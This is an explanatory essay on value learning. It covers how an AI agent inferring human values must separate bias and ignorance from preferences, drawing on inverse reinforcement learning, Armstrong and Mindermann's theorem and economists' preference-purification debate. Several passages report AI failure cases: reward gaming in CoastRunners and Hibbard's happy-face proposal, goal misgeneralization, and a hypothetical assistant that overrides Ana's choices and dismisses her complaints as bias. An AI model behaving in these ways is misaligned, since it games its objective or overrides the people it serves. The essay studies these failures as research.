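# How value-learning agents interpret bias and human knowledge

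## Why does a value-learning agent need the concepts of bias and knowledge?

In value learning, designers build an AI agent to find out what people value and act on what it finds, instead of writing the agent's goal down in advance. Most of its evidence is people's behaviour, meaning what they choose, say and avoid. This evidence is imperfect because people give in to impulses they regret and act on false information. An agent that assumes every choice reflects a person's values will learn some mistakes as if they were values. To correct for mistakes, the agent needs some idea of what a mistake is, which depends mostly on the concepts of bias and human knowledge. Bias is a systematic departure of a person's choices from what would serve their values, given what they believe. Human knowledge is what the person knew or believed when choosing.

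### Why designers would have an agent infer values

Goals that people write by hand tend to leave something out. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a learning agent never finished the course, because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) raises the same concern about much more capable machines. The goal "cure cancer", taken literally, does not rule out kidnapping test subjects. Soares also discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a machine produce as many of them as it can. The easiest way to do that is to mass-produce small animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. Forbidding animatronics would not fix this, because the machine's goal would still be to trigger the recogniser as often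 as possible.

Soares compares specifying an agent's goals to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a usable definition of how a cat looks, so engineers train a recogniser on examples. Similarly, in value learning the agent learns its goals instead of having engineers write them down.

Imitating people would be simpler than learning their values, but *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by Rohin Shah, argues that imitation can at best match human performance, while an agent that has learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes a three-step plan: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to those preferences.

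The best-known technique for the middle step is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that set out the problem in 2000, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what goes wrong when the method rests on a false model of the person, use driving as their illustration. The situations are the possible positions of the car, the actions are signals to the wheel and brake, and the record is what an expert driver did in each situation. In the Bayesian version the agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate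 reward function R and updates it on the record:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Each factor is the probability that someone with reward function R would take action a in situation s. To calculate these probabilities, the agent needs a theory of how people's desires lead to their actions. The usual theory is that people choose the best action, with some random error. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still describes these methods as assuming that people act effectively to get what they want.

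Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put the idea in a more general form. His complaint about reinforcement learning was that it yields agents whose goal is to maximise reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. The value learners he defined hold a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which scores complete histories of what the agent does and observes, together with a probability for each candidate that depends on the history. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

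Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

where h ranges over the ways the future could go and U over the candidates. For each possible future, the agent works out which utility functions that future would support, scores the future by them, and averages. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the point with a drone that delivers a sandwich: the drone has to judge an action by the utility function it will have after acting.

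For example, an agent that fetches someone's lunch might consider two candidates, one that gives 1 to a doughnut and 0 to a salad, and one that does the reverse. If the history so far makes the doughnut candidate 70% likely, fetching a doughnut scores 0.7 under the formula and fetching a salad scores 0.3. Asking first, if the answer settles the matter, scores 1 minus a penalty for the delay, which gives the agent a reason to keep learning.

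Dewey claims that his agents can learn any utility function, provided that designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. His formula represents this with the term P(U | h) but doesn't specify its values. Someone therefore has to decide how far a purchase, a complaint or a sigh should move the agent towards one candidate utility function or another.

### Rewards, beliefs and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms for what has to go into that blank. A policy, written π, is the full mapping from situations to the person's actions. A reward function R formally represents the person's values by giving each outcome a number. In their version, it scores each situation-action pair between −1 and 1. A planner p is whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward function into a policy. A planner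 and a reward function form a decomposition of the observed policy if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π.

Their planner contains everything that stands between values and behaviour, false beliefs included. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, keep beliefs separate and represent them as a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. With beliefs b pulled out of the planner, behaviour becomes

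p(R, b) = π

The agent observes at most the right-hand side, so it can infer R only by making assumptions about p and b. Assumptions about b concern what the person knows, while those about p concern bias, meaning where the person's choices go systematically wrong.

### Ana and the doughnut

Ana walks past a salad bar and buys a doughnut next door. Her value-learning assistant sees this and has to decide what to do for her tomorrow. She may prefer doughnuts. She may prefer salad but have given in to a temptation she would rather resist. Or she may prefer salad but have mistakenly thought the salad bar was shut.

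| Reading | Reward (R) | Belief (b) | Planner (p) | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | doughnut above salad | salad bar is open | takes the best option | leave her alone, or find a better doughnut |
| Temptation | salad above doughnut | salad bar is open | gives too much weight to what comes first | order the salad in the morning, or suggest another route |
| False belief | salad above doughnut | salad bar is shut | takes the best option | tell her it is open |

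Ana makes the same purchase in all three rows, but help that fits one row can be useless or harmful in another. Telling her the opening hours doesn't help if she already knew them and could not resist. A detour around the doughnut counter helps someone struggling with temptation but is an intrusion on someone who likes doughnuts. An assistant that concludes she prefers doughnuts and starts bringing them to her desk does the most damage in the temptation case, because it makes what she is trying to avoid easier to get.

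The temptation row needs a mechanism to explain why Ana chooses what she values less. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology in which a person multiplies the value of something d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. They also split each meal's value into one part received on arrival and another received one step later. In an invented example with k = 1, the doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the salad is worth 1 on arrival and 4 a step later. Without discounting, the salad wins by 5 to 2. Nine steps before lunch, Ana also prefers the salad, by about 0.46 to 0.24. At the counters, the later values count for half, so the doughnut is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and the salad 1 + 2 = 3, and she buys the doughnut. Her error is systematic, so she will repeat it tomorrow, and an assistant that models errors only as random noise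 will become more confident each day that she prefers doughnuts.

The study by Evans and colleagues uses an example similar to Ana's. Their simulated diner, Alice, sets off by the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and ends up eating there. The researchers showed 31 people this path, told them nothing about Alice's tastes or knowledge, and asked them to explain it. The three most common explanations appealed to the same factors as Ana's three readings: a preference for that particular shop, ignorance (she had not known that a nearer branch was open), and temptation. False beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people knew that the diner's information was accurate and had already watched two trips that suggested she liked the café, and they gave temptation the highest ratings. People interpreted the same walk differently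 depending on what they assumed about Alice's knowledge and tastes.

In another test, allowing for a bias pointed to a different preference than counting choices did. Fifty people saw a diner choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The researchers' model, which allowed for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. With a margin of error of seven points either way, that majority is too thin to show that people reliably look beyond the count. But if people simply equated the most frequent choice with the most valued one, nearly all of them would have said the diner preferred the doughnut shop.

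Ana's mistaken belief also resembles an example from Steinhardt and Evans, in which someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew about the closure has to find another reason for the trip, and may conclude that they like going for walks. That conclusion would be wrong even if the algorithm made no calculation errors, because its assumption about what the person knew was false.

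### What makes a concept definitional

Agents often have wrong concepts, and they usually find out. Suppose an agent's job is to get lorries across a river, and its concept of a bridge leaves out the weight the bridge must carry. The bridge collapses under the lorries, and the agent has failed by its own measure. The agent was using the concept to reach a goal that something else had fixed, so failing at the goal exposed the flaw in the concept.

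Now suppose the assistant's goal is to serve Ana's values after correcting for her biases, and it wrongly classifies her fondness for doughnuts as a bias. It reroutes her walk and cancels her orders. She eats more salad, which the assistant counts as success. When she complains, it attributes the complaint to the same bias. The assistant is succeeding by every measure it tracks, but it has misunderstood its goal. A concept like bias can be called definitional because it helps define the agent's goal, so an agent that misunderstands the concept can't discover the mistake by checking whether it has met the goal. "Definitional" is a working label, not an established term.

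Stuart Armstrong makes a related argument in *Learning values, or defining them?*. He compares the question of whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee let the goal stand. The teapot question has an answer whether or not anyone finds it. The relevant facts about the match are all known, so the answer depends only on what we mean by "won". Armstrong thinks that in most cases a procedure for learning values defines them, and that designers should ask whether the definition is a good one. Researchers tend instead to present the procedure as a search for a true reward that already exists. Someone who believes that Ana has perfectly determinate values can accept most of Armstrong's argument, since her assistant will still act on whatever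 its procedure returns.

An agent with a wrong concept of bias or knowledge can often still predict behaviour well. Christiano points out that the usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, leads only to mimicry. An assistant that acts on a perfect model of Ana buys doughnuts exactly when she does. To do better than Ana, it needs a model of her mistakes so that it can discard those parts of her behaviour, but predictive accuracy doesn't determine which parts are mistakes. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Even when the right interpretation does predict better, the difference can be tiny. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time.

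This problem affects the concept of bias more than the concept of knowledge. Whether Ana thought the salad bar was shut is a fact about her, and later events can provide evidence about it. If somebody puts up a large "open" sign and she walks straight in, it becomes more likely that she had falsely believed it was shut. But two assistants could agree on every prediction about her and still disagree about whether eating doughnuts is a weakness or a pleasure for her. People outside the agent, especially Ana, can also notice errors that its own measure of success misses. This helps somewhat, provided the agent does not dismiss her objection as another sign of bias.

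### Three ways to go wrong

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the designer's problem into two parts, getting an agent to understand its user's intentions and getting it to achieve them robustly. The first part can fail in two different ways, so there are three possible failures in all.

If an agent's model of people contains only preferences and random noise, it has no concept of temptation and cannot infer it. Observing Ana for longer only makes the agent more confident in its error. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value.

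An agent may instead have the concept but lack the evidence to apply it. The assistant knows what temptation and false beliefs are, but still cannot tell which explains Tuesday's doughnut. In an interview for Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Owain Evans described a person who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute party invitation. This could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Asking Ana a good question might settle her case. Watching her may never do so, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observed behaviour cannot single out one reward function without added assumptions.

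Finally, the agent could have the right concept and be able to apply it, but act on a different one. Soares compares this to humans, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Armstrong's *Learning values versus learning knowledge* describes an agent ordered to make chocolate bars but given an incomplete definition of them. The agent could end up with two concepts, a loose one that makes the order easy to fill and an accurate one for thinking about real chocolate bars. Commenters objected that this happens only if a designer separates the goal from the rest of the agent's knowledge, which nobody has reason to do. Armstrong answered that connecting the two is not enough, because the designer must also make sure that the words in the goal come to mean what people meant by them.

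Experiments show that an agent can behave in this way even without a definition to exploit. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and that had a partner to follow. When the partner took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward, while still steering skilfully around obstacles. The feedback had been correct throughout. The experiment clearly shows an agent acting on the wrong goal, but it only suggests that the agent knew better, because it does not show that the agent had any grasp of the correct order. The experiment also does not involve a motive, though a value learner might have one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that such an agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and that the old values can affect how willingly it learns.

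The three failures may look the same to Ana, because each one brings a doughnut to her desk, but they need different fixes. An agent that models human mistakes only as noise needs a richer model of people. One that cannot tell temptation from a false belief needs better evidence or further assumptions. Neither fix would help an agent that already understands Ana well but acts on something other than that understanding.

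## What makes a choice biased or ill-informed?

A designer who wants to fix Ana's assistant might tell it to serve her values "after correcting for bias and ignorance". Both corrections are hard to specify. People use the word "bias" for at least four different things, and even those who mean cognitive bias disagree about how to tell a biased choice from a sound one. To correct for ignorance, an agent has to work out what a person would want if they knew more, and philosophers disagree about whether that question always has an answer.

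### Four things called bias

Imagine a manager who scores job applications with the help of an AI assistant. Late in the afternoon she is tired and marks people down, so she rejects some applicants she would have wanted to hire. This is a cognitive bias. Averaged over the year, her scores also run five points above how well people later do the job. A statistician would call that a bias too, meaning the difference between what an estimate comes to on average and the true value:

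bias = E[estimate] − true value

She also assumes that applicants with similar records will do similar work. Her past hires don't prove this, but without an assumption like this she could learn nothing from them. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias, a tendency to prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. She also gives women lower scores than men with the same record, which is a social prejudice.

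An assistant that tried to remove everything called "bias" would remove inductive bias as well, and could then predict nothing about anyone. If it looked only for cognitive bias, it might leave prejudice in place. When a manager sincerely wants an office full of men, marking women down serves her values efficiently, and the objection to it is moral. Many cases involve both prejudice and cognitive bias. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm revealed a gender bias that nobody had noticed in the individual decisions. Managers who would be dismayed by that pattern have a prejudice that is also a cognitive bias, because it works against what they want.

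### Bias as broken symmetry

In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) argues that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. A referee who favours one team departs from impartiality. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, but nobody blames the coin, so Kelly separates a pejorative sense of the word from a neutral one. He adds that these standards typically demand symmetry, meaning that like cases are treated alike. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, adopt this idea and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard".

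*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) opens its critique of behavioural economics with a well-known experiment that fits this definition. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug as a gift and then gave the prices at which they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, so they faced the same choice, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The students treated like cases differently, and the obvious explanation is that losing a mug matters more to people than gaining one. However, the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

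Removing every bias in Kelly's neutral sense would be a bad goal for a value learner because, as Waters and Honenberger point out, preferences are themselves asymmetries. Anyone who likes one meal better than another treats the two differently, so an agent that removed every asymmetry would have no values left to serve. Waters and Honenberger propose that a bias is unacceptable only if it makes something less accurate, treats people unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or probability. The ideal of reasoning matters most for cognitive bias, but there is no agreed ideal for reasoning about what to choose.

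Kelly's account may also cover too much. A critical review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a referee who misapplies a rule of basketball in the same way to both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules, but most people would call him incompetent, not biased. Kelly discusses similar cases himself, such as someone who keeps making the same mistake in long division. He answers that his account captures the theoretically important notion, and that he can accept some departures from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks that counting habitual errors of logic as biases goes well beyond the margins. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the word "bias" has no neutral sense.

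One of the reviewer's examples helps distinguish bias from ignorance. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had. On the reviewer's reading, Kelly has to call them biased because they departed from a norm of truth. An agent that adopted Kelly's view would treat anyone with misleading evidence as a poor reasoner and discount their judgement, even though they only lacked a fact.

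Kelly also stresses that people's views about a topic shape whom they regard as biased about it. The same would apply to a machine. For example, an agent that ranks health above pleasure would classify most people's lunch choices as biased.

### The promise and the party

Owain Evans's example in Davey, about someone who promises to clean the house and then can't resist a party, is a good case for comparing standards of cognitive bias. Suppose this person, Tom, made the promise to his flatmate on Monday and went to the party on Friday. Breaking the promise may have wronged the flatmate, but a choice can be wrong without being biased. The agent needs to determine whether Tom's choice went against his own values.

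Economists usually test choices against axioms of consistency. One of them, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another requires that preferences stay the same when only irrelevant circumstances change. Friday's choice cannot break any of these axioms by itself, since an inconsistency takes at least two choices. When Tom made his promise on Monday, he was choosing between cleaning and an empty evening. His choices on the two days are consistent if he ranks parties above cleaning and cleaning above an empty evening.

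Suppose instead that Tom said on Monday that he would clean even if a party came up. Choosing the party on Friday then seems to contradict his earlier choice. An agent could still remove the conflict by treating "a party chosen on Monday" and "a party chosen on Friday" as different options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reject this sort of redescription for a practical reason. If the description of a party includes who chose it and when, anyone deciding on Tom's behalf faces options he never had, so his own choices offer no guidance. But an agent that accepts their argument knows only that Tom's choices conflict, not whether he went wrong on Monday or on Friday.

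The most famous violation of the axioms, the Allais paradox, leaves the same gap. The decision theorist Leonard Savage presented it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

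Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Tickets 12 to 100 can't justify this, because they pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4. On the remaining tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, therefore allows someone to prefer 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, but doesn't favour either pattern. Savage admitted that he was drawn to the inconsistent answers himself, and thought that a person has to settle such conflicts by reflection.

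Another standard counts a choice as biased if the person later rejects it on reflection. Some evidence supports giving weight to judgements made at a distance from the choice. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used Facebook 22% less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

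But a person's later judgement depends on when someone asks for it. Tom may regret the party on Saturday morning, in a dirty kitchen, but ten years later he may remember the party and not the kitchen. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, give the example of Joe, who buys cake in a cafeteria and regrets it in front of the mirror. Joe is attending to his waistline at the mirror, just as he was attending to the cake in the cafeteria. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted that too. Joe cannot settle which judgement to trust by naming the setting in which he is most himself, because his answer may also change with the setting.

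The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a way of choosing by how well it works in the environment where people use it. On this view, simple rules can be rational even when they break the axioms. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys several such rules. Herbert Simon proposed that people "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough, because they lack the time, knowledge or computing power to find the best one. Another rule is tallying, in which people count the reasons for and against an option without considering how much each one matters. Tallying works well in many settings and carries over to new problems.

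Tom may have a rule of saying yes whenever a friend invites him out. The rule helps him keep his friends and does little harm if invitations are rare and chores can wait, but it serves him badly if invitations come every week and his flatmate is about to throw him out over undone chores. A value learner can't judge the rule without knowing what serves Tom, which is what it is trying to learn. Gigerenzer's approach is easier to justify where researchers can measure success independently, for instance by checking whether a prediction came true.

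| Standard | Tom made a mistake if | What the agent must still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent choice | on Monday he had already ruled out going to a party | whether Monday's choice or Friday's was the mistake |
| Later judgement | he regrets going | when, and in what setting, his regret counts |
| Fit with the environment | saying yes to friends works out badly for him over many evenings | which results count as working out badly |

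The three standards can easily give different verdicts on the same choice. Suppose that Tom never ruled out parties, that he regrets this one the next morning, and that saying yes to friends has served him well for years. His choice was a mistake by the standard of later judgement, but not by the other two. An assistant that uses regret might start hiding invitations from him, while one that uses either of the other standards would pass them on. If Tom had ruled out parties, feels no regret, and is about to lose his home over the housework, all three verdicts are reversed. Defining bias as a departure from what serves Tom's values doesn't settle which standard to use, because the standards are different ways of finding out what those values are.

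### What a better-informed person would want

Some philosophers and economists have tried to define a person's real preferences as the ones they would have under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that people's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also left hostile preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy, out of the total that society should satisfy, so he treated the prejudiced manager's problem separately from mistakes.

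The philosopher Peter Railton gave a slightly different account in 1986. He held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want for them as they actually are. This can differ from what the informed version would want for themselves. A fully informed smoker has no reason to read a leaflet about lung disease, because he already knows what is in it, but he would still want his uninformed self to read it.

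*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* ends with a smoker of this kind, who smokes only because of a false belief that it barely affects health. (Most smokers want to quit, as Morewedge and colleagues note, but this one sees no reason to.) The paper asks whether an AI should help such a person smoke. It also offers a way to see what the false belief changes. A person's value for an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference they expect it to make through other things they care about:

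V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ Impact(o, x)

Suppose the smoker values smoking at 10 in itself, staying healthy at 0 and serious illness at −200. He thinks that smoking raises his chance of illness from 10% to 11%. The impact is −200 × 0.01 = −2, so smoking has a total value of 8 and he wants to smoke. If smoking really raises the chance to 30%, the impact is −200 × 0.20 = −40 and the total is −30. His values are the same in both calculations, so an agent that serves his informed preference keeps those values and corrects only his belief about the risk. Correct information doesn't always change the choice. If he valued smoking at 50 in itself, the total would be 10 even with the right figure, and he would keep smoking.

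Should the agent serve the smoker's actual preference or his informed one? Buying him cigarettes harms his health, which he values far more than smoking. Refusing means overruling him for a reason he doesn't accept, and the agent could be wrong about the risk or about how much he enjoys smoking. In this case, telling him about the risk is better than either. If he then loses interest in smoking, or carries on because the pleasure is worth the risk to him, his actual and informed preferences agree. The hard choice remains only if he hears the evidence and doesn't believe it.

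Telling him works because he lacks only one simple fact. David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information about a whole life is harder to provide. To compare life as a monk with life as a touring musician, someone would have to know what each is like from the inside. If they live through one life after another, the earlier ones change how the later ones feel. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives, so nobody with full information could experience them properly. If they instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, we have little reason to expect a sane and settled verdict. Sobel also worried that someone who knew this much might see an ordinary life the way most people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

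Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information changes the person who receives it. Nobody has the memory and imagination to take in everything about every possible life, and someone who did might have a different character. It isn't clear why that person's opinion should settle what is good for Tom.

Railton's version partly meets these objections. The informed Tom is advising the actual Tom, so it doesn't matter if he has outgrown parties himself, though Rosati can still ask why his advice has authority. A defender can also require the informed person to know less. The smoker needs to know about his lungs, not about life in a monastery, and learning this leaves him recognisably the same person. This reply works for everyday cases, including Ana's mistake about the opening hours, but someone now has to decide which facts are relevant. When a person is choosing a career or religion,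 deciding that may be most of the problem. So an agent can safely give more weight to informed preferences when the missing information is narrow and factual, but has much less guidance when a person would have to become someone else to have it.

### The economists' dispute

Economists face the same problem as the designers of a value learner when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally relied on people's choices, but Sugden (2023) says they began to take the problem seriously around 2000, because choices turned out to vary with things that have nothing to do with anyone's interests. The usual response, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, and measure welfare by those preferences. Richard Thaler and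 Cass Sunstein popularized the approach in *Nudge*. They consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which is close to Harsanyi's definition.

One version of purification works much like a value learner. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They propose that the doctor fit a model with adjustable settings for two biases, the misjudging of probabilities and the extra weight people give to losses. The doctor then resets both to their unbiased values and acts on the preferences that remain. If economists applied this to the mugs and attributed the whole gap to the weight on losses, they would conclude that sellers inflate the price about 2.3 times and that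 the mug is really worth $3.12. That answer depends on the assumption that the weight on losses is an error. Someone who thought people appreciate a mug only once they own it would settle on $7.12.

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid this by not assuming hidden preferences at all. They define welfare directly by choice. Each situation consists of a set of options and an "ancillary condition", a circumstance such as the time of choosing or the wording of the offer that may affect the choice but that the economist doesn't count as part of the options. Their basic relation, P*, holds as follows:

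x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

A person might value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. They would keep the mug over $2 in both settings, so the mug ranks above $2. They would take $10 over the mug in both settings, so $10 ranks above the mug. Between $3.12 and $7.12 their choice depends on the setting, and Bernheim and Rangel tell the economist to accept the ambiguity. They prove that this ranking is never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some choice.

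If Tom never picks an empty evening at home when he could go to the party or clean, an agent could conclude that he is better off doing either than sitting at home alone. It could not rank the party against cleaning. Economists may delete suspect choices, such as those people make when someone has confused them, but Bernheim and Rangel accept that choice patterns cannot show which of two choices at different times to delete. Some people would trust the choice Tom made on Monday, when he wasn't tempted, while others would trust Friday's, on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The criterion also has trouble with consistent mistakes. The misinformed smoker buys cigarettes at every opportunity, so the agent would count smoking as good for him unless it first deleted the choices he made under his false belief.

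Infante and colleagues reject purification more thoroughly. They argue that it treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists don't literally believe this, but their method works only if people would have coherent preferences once their errors were gone. To test this assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it, but he may still be unable to work out by reasoning how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front. Joe's choices can then vary with the display even though there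 is no mistake to correct and no hidden preference to recover.

Purifiers might answer that the inner agent is real and is the slow, reflective half of the mind that psychologists call System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems to assist it, so we shouldn't assume that System 2 could produce complete and coherent preferences by itself. They add that a prominent display changes what people buy by directing their attention, and that calling one way of directing attention "correct" adds nothing to this explanation. This is a good reason not to take hidden preferences for granted, but it doesn't prove that nobody has them. Infante and colleagues also accept that some errors are uncontroversial. For example, when suppliers sell identical energy at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has almost certainly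 made a mistake.

Hausman defends a limited use of purification. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, Hausman thinks economists can conclude that health matters more to him than sweets, without imagining an inner agent. Infante and colleagues reply with the example of Joe at the mirror, whose regrets depend on where he is standing. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases another defence on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a perfect process of reasoning. This removes the need for an inner reasoner but leaves the problem of the mugs, because a set of preferences can be made to fit together in more than one way. Thoma (2021) accepts that Sugden's criticism of hidden preferences is powerful. She argues that economists need a different reason for respecting choices, and that Bernheim and Rangel's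 approach can survive the criticism if economists adopt one.

Both sides of the dispute take seriously the idea that people may not fully rank their options before they choose. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, even thinks people probably weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question about their well-being. If he is right, an agent that assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions for Tom may be making a mistake that more data cannot fix. It would treat his wavering between the party and the housework as a gap in its own knowledge and keep looking for a preference he hasn't yet formed.

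## Can the agent separate bias from values by watching behaviour?

Even if Tom does have settled preferences, and his assistant has watched him long enough to predict everything he will ever do, it still could not tell which of his choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is consistent with every possible set of values. They also argue that the usual remedy, choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does not help. The proof takes only two lines, but the argument about simplicity is harder, and one step in it is still a conjecture.

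### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann make the agent's task as easy as they can by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy and understands the environment perfectly. The agent would therefore learn nothing from watching more. If speaking counts as an action, the policy also includes every answer the person would give to questions about their own values.

Their theorem has two parts:

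- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part is true because, for any reward function R, we can define p as the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. The second part is true by definition, since a planner that can produce π must produce it from some reward function.

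If someone claims that Tom loathes parties and cares only about housework, some planner turns those values into exactly what Tom does, including going to parties. An agent that starts by assuming a planner instead will find values that fit his behaviour. If it assumes that Tom always takes his best option, it concludes that he wanted to go to the party, but if it assumes that he always takes his worst, it concludes that he dreaded going.

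Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. It also shows up as a gap in the Bayesian method, which needs the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is the agent's belief, before it sees any evidence, about how people turn values into actions. Until a designer supplies P(p), the agent cannot compute the left-hand side and so cannot update.

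How badly could an agent do if it acted anyway? The usual measure is regret, the gap between what the agent's own policy α earns by the standard of R and the most that any policy could earn:

Reg(α, R) = V*(R) − V(α, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a 2017 result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for any policy the agent picks, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. The worst possible regret is the gap between the best and worst policies under R, the reward function for which that gap is largest. The best score under the reversed function, −R, is the worst score under R with the sign flipped, so the agent's regrets under R and −R add up to that gap. At least one of them must therefore be half the gap or more.

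For example, suppose Ana's lunch scores 1 if the assistant brings what she values and −1 if it brings the other thing. Over two days, the worst assistant gets both lunches wrong and scores −2 instead of 2, a regret of 4. An assistant that hedges by bringing a doughnut on Monday and a salad on Tuesday has a regret of 2 whichever she prefers, and hedging can't do better than this. An assistant that brings the same lunch both days risks the full 4. This is a bound on the worst case and doesn't show how often that case would occur.

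### Three decompositions that fit everyone

Some of the decompositions that the theorem allows are so crude that they fit any person whatever. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate and build three of them from the policy itself. They start with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

A planner that always picks the highest-scoring action produces the policy π when given the reward function R_π. A planner that always picks the lowest-scoring action produces the same policy when given −R_π. A planner that ignores rewards and follows π as a fixed rule produces π even when the reward function is zero everywhere.

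| Reading | What the person values | How the person chooses | What counts as a bias | What an agent that adopts it has reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully rational | doing exactly what they do | takes the best action | nothing | keep their behaviour as it is |
| Fully anti-rational | doing anything else | takes the worst action | everything | bring about whatever they would not have done |
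| Indifferent | nothing | follows a fixed rule | nothing | nothing in particular |

The fully rational reading is stranger than the ordinary view that Ana likes doughnuts, because it treats even her mistakes as what she wanted. If she misreads a timetable and walks to the wrong platform, it implies that she wanted to be on that platform. On the anti-rational reading, she hates whatever she chooses to do, including buying doughnuts and looking before she crosses the road. On the indifferent reading, she buys doughnuts automatically, without any preference for them.

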